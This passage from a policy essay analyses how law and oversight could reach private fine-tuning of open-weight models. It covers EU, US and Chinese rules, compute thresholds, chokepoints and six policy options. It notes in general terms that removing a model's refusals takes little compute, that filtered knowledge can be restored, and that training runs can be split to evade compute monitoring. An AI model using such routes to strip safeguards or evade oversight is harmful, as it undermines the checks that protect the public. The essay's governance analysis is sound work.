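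How much a ban would achieve depends largely on what the private training contributed. If the downloaded model could already design the pathogen with a little prompting, banning his fine-tuning would achieve very little, and the important decision was the developer's choice to release the model. If the model lacked one crucial skill and his records supplied it, the training was the dangerous act, and tests of the original model might have missed the danger.

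Many people would leave the woman with the small model alone but stop the man with the capable one. A rule based on the base model's capability could distinguish these cases without anyone reading a diary. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* suggests a similar rule for computing power, under which people could use a certain amount without questions but would have to reveal their identity or purpose to use more.

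Toner's objection to long-term controls applies to any such threshold. The first model with a given dangerous ability may need a huge computing cluster, but within a couple of years a high-end gaming chip can often run an equally capable one. To keep covering the same ability, the authority would have to keep lowering its threshold to include smaller models and more ordinary machines, until even the woman with the diary had to report.

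## What law reaches now and what a rule would have to control

Someone who fine-tunes a small model on her diary breaks no AI law in the European Union, the United States or China. Her fine-tuning is permitted in the sense that nobody is punished for doing it. "Permitted" could also mean at least three other things. Companies may sell private fine-tuning as a service, even on servers whose contents they can't read; people may publish the adapters they make; or the law may allow fine-tuning only on stated conditions, such as passing a safety test. A government could leave home users alone and still forbid companies to sell fine-tuning that they can't inspect.

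Present AI law is mostly about selling and publishing models. It rarely affects someone who trains a model and keeps it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document the model. If a model poses systemic risk, as defined in the Act, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

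The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. Uploading a model to a public site or building it into a phone app places it on the market, but keeping it on a home computer for personal use does not. A hospital consortium's position is less certain, because internal use also counts as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. If a consortium places a model on the market, its coordinator is usually the provider.

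Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the European Commission uses a rough test of whether the modification took more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls outside a provider's duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

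The compute test fits badly with the principle behind it, because removing a capable model's refusals takes very little computation yet could greatly increase its systemic risk. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the risk. By the same reasoning, developers should foresee what smaller modifications can do, including the removal of safeguards, and plan for it before they release a model. The Act doesn't exempt open-weight developers from its systemic-risk duties, so they arguably already bear much of the responsibility for later fine-tuning.

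### One fine-tuning run against the thresholds

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, the equivalent of about 75 long books. The usual estimate of training compute gives

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. A rented server with eight data-centre chips, each managing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish in about 22 minutes. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs roughly $6.

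| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of this run |
|---|---|---|
| California's definition of a frontier model | $10^{26}$ | 24 million |
| EU fallback for modifying a model with systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 800,000 |
| Limit on fine-tuning proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 | $10^{23}$ | 24,000 |
| EU fallback for modifying any other general-purpose model | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 7,900 |

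The international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed to prevent superintelligence probably has the strictest published limit on fine-tuning. Even so, the person in this example could use 24,000 times as much data before reaching it. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to a filtered model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which is well below every threshold in the table.

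Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because any limit low enough to cover a small, dangerous run on a large model would also cover ordinary work such as a hospital's. A hospital that trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of discharge letters uses $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, 11 times as many as the run above. A rule would have to depend on what the base model can do and what the training adds, which an operation count does not measure.

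### California and the laws modelled on it

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations includes both initial training and later fine-tuning. Under the definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer must have personally used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A hospital that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model with a few quintillion operations therefore does not qualify as a frontier developer.

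The strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An earlier version would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law dropped them, so California doesn't require outside audits even of the largest developers.

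The same digest describes a separate California law that matters more to people who publish fine-tuned models. Since January 2026, developers who offer Californians a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, have had to post documentation about its training data. Fine-tuning can count as such a modification. The duty begins when the system becomes publicly available, so it doesn't affect private use.

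American law has moved further from covering altered models in 2026. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March removed that provision and adopted California's language. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

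These laws may not last. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *The FRONTIER Act*, a July federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, uses the same threshold as California, so it would not cover ordinary fine-tuning either.

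### Data protection law

European privacy law gives hospitals good reasons to keep their data where it is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, gives health records extra protection and restricts transfers outside the EU. Federated fine-tuning makes these rules easier to follow because the records never leave the hospital.

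The GDPR doesn't let the hospital refuse inspection, though. An organisation must be able to show that it complies, and data protection authorities can demand access to its premises and the personal data it holds. The GDPR also covers training on personal data that stays local. Attackers can recover text from model updates, so an update may be personal data too. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

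An authority could therefore audit every hospital in a consortium, but it would be looking for misuse of patients' information and would have no particular reason to test whether the model helps people make weapons. The GDPR does not cover the woman with the diary, because it exempts purely personal and household activities.

### Weights as speech

American law adds a constitutional limit. The district court in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case objected to the export rules because they required him to get the government's permission before publishing, which is known as a prior restraint. No comparable ruling covers model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) wrote in October that it is still unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

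Views differ widely on how far the First Amendment limits laws on AI models. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional, but rejects the view that safety laws generally are.

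The outcome matters most for rules on publishing. In 1965 the Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A law that required a licence to publish weights could include the same safeguards, although a safety test that takes months would be hard to finish by a short deadline. Duties on a company that sells fine-tuning look more like ordinary business regulation. A ban on private training would probably be the hardest to defend under strict scrutiny, since it would restrict many harmless people to stop a few dangerous ones.

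### Export controls and Chinese models

The United States first tried to control exports of model weights in January 2025. The rule excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

The order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 was an "is informed" letter, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence without writing a general rule. According to the essay, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and receives a reply. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, according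 to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that any business could download it. The government could interrupt access to Anthropic's models because Anthropic ran them on its own servers, but it had no such control over GLM-5.2.

American officials then suggested that the administration would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press. Such restrictions could keep American companies from building on Chinese models, but would not stop anyone from privately fine-tuning a copy of GLM-5.3 they had already downloaded.

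China has so far let its developers publish model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that observers have expected the government to force a more closed approach since DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, but that new open models have continued to appear.

It is hard to predict whether this will last. Webster points out that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same July speech, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the Chinese public and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. So in China too, private fine-tuning is mostly outside AI law until someone offers the model as a service.

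### Where a rule could take hold

A regulator who wanted to control private fine-tuning would need someone to regulate, and the best candidate is the developer who decides whether to release the base model, because that decision comes before any private copy exists. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

**Hosting sites** could test the adapters people upload and remove dangerous ones. The European Commission treats the uploader of a model, not the site, as its provider, so a new rule would probably have to explicitly require sites to do this. Removal would slow an adapter's spread, although people could still share copies directly. Sites couldn't test private adapters, because those are never uploaded to them.

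**Coordinators** can set conditions for joining a federation. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing these conditions as code. A hospital that wants to use a shared model would present evidence, such as a data owner's signature or a hardware attestation. A program would check the evidence and issue a pass, and the software controlling access to the model would accept only that pass. Fed-BioMed, a system for medical research, already requires each site to approve a training job before it runs. Flower, another federated learning system, offers companies logs that record individual gradients. These logs would help a regulator, but they could reveal the patient data that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

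**App stores and operating systems** matter mainly for phones. Apple can reject a fine-tuning app, and its memory limit already keeps larger models off the iPhone. Owners of desktop computers can generally install whatever they like.

Cloud companies already record who rents which chips and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable for oversight today, and identity checks on customers as achievable soon. Software has also recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their training. Even if it worked perfectly, the company would learn only that a customer had trained something. A $6 job would not stand out among thousands of others. Kryś and colleagues warn that larger customers can split a run among several providers to stay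 under a threshold. One training run over the internet synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic to notice.

**Chips** could count their own operations. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100. But no working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 years for the chips to become common. If work began now, they would be common by 2032 at the earliest, and older chips would still work. A counter would also have the same weakness as any compute threshold. Restricting who can buy chips may give governments more time, but Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that such controls can delay China's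 progress without securing a lasting American lead.

| Point of control | Phone federation | Hospital consortium | Open network | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the base model | Yes, unless the company keeps its model closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting site | Rarely | When members download or publish a model | When participants download or publish a model | When the owner downloads or publishes a model |
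| Coordinator | The company | Yes | Partly in today's networks; none in a pure one | None |
| App store or operating system | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | On phones, but rarely on desktops |
| Cloud service | If the company rents servers | If members rent servers | For participants who rent | If the owner rents |
| Chips that count operations | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

In general, the less a network depends on a coordinator, the harder it is to enforce any rule, because nobody can change the whole system or be held responsible for it.

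### Six policies compared

| Policy | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unaudited fine-tuning of capable models | Honest users lose a private tool | Attackers can train in secret |
| Require a licence | Officials decide who may train | People can get the weights without a licence |
| Give legal protection to those who supply attestations or proofs | Victims may find it harder to win compensation | Attackers have no use for the protection |
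| Put duties on coordinators only | Hospitals and phone companies do the paperwork | Home computers and networks without a coordinator escape |
| Control the release of weights | Users get fewer open models, or get them later | Weights that are already public stay public |
| Invest in defences | Governments and companies must keep paying | Defences may arrive too late |

A ban on private training would be harder to enforce than a ban on releasing weights, and in *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether even a release ban would be possible. Police would mostly discover illegal training while investigating something else. A narrower offence is easier to justify. A British bill introduced in February 2025 would make it a crime to create or possess an AI model optimised to generate child abuse images. It targets one kind of harmful model and requires nothing from anyone else. Parliament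 could write a similar offence for models trained to help with biological weapons. This would help prosecutors who already had a suspect, but it would do little to help police find one.

A licence makes most sense for companies that sell fine-tuning, because they have premises, customers and a business to lose. Extending it to individuals would mean judging large numbers of applicants before they had done anything wrong. Large companies could also afford the application more easily than a small hospital or a volunteer project.

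**Legal protection** would reward people for making themselves easier to check. If a patient sued, a hospital that could prove it had screened its data and used an approved base model might be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The EU has tried something comparable with its code of practice for general-purpose models. In the first year of the rules, the Commission treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out all the code's commitments.

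The protection should also depend on tests of the finished model. Otherwise a company could train a model on bad medical advice, prove that it had followed the agreed procedure and use the proof in its defence. The protection would not yet be available for the most capable open-weight models, because published methods of attestation and proof have been shown to work only on much smaller ones.

**Duties on coordinators** suit the hospital consortium and the phone federation. A coordinator could test the final weights, keep records of who took part and stop distributing a model that failed. None of this requires access to patient records. But if the duties became expensive, some groups might switch to a network without a coordinator. Regulators could reduce that incentive by applying the duties only to fine-tuning of capable base models.

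**Control at release** can range from compulsory testing to prohibition. *Responsibility follows control* would let governments block a release only if rules on products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Tech Policy Press also opposes banning open models, but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The most useful requirement for this debate would be a worst-case test before release, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

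An American rule could not have applied this test to GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released it in China. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. The controls would also make American models less attractive when people in many countries already build on Chinese ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to develop safer open-weight models instead. Many people would choose those models voluntarily if they were good enough, but someone planning an attack would still choose whichever model was most helpful.

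**Investment in defences** is the only one of the six policies that doesn't depend on knowing who trained a model. Truth on the Market argues that a mix of open and closed models helps because it lets defensive tools spread widely. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend preparing society for misuse, alongside better technical safeguards and new standards. A school or hospital with well-maintained software is safer from any attacker, whether they fine-tuned a model or downloaded one. The work has to continue as models improve, and the organisations that most need it often have the least money. Investment in defences also doesn't close the gap in biology that worries Amodei.
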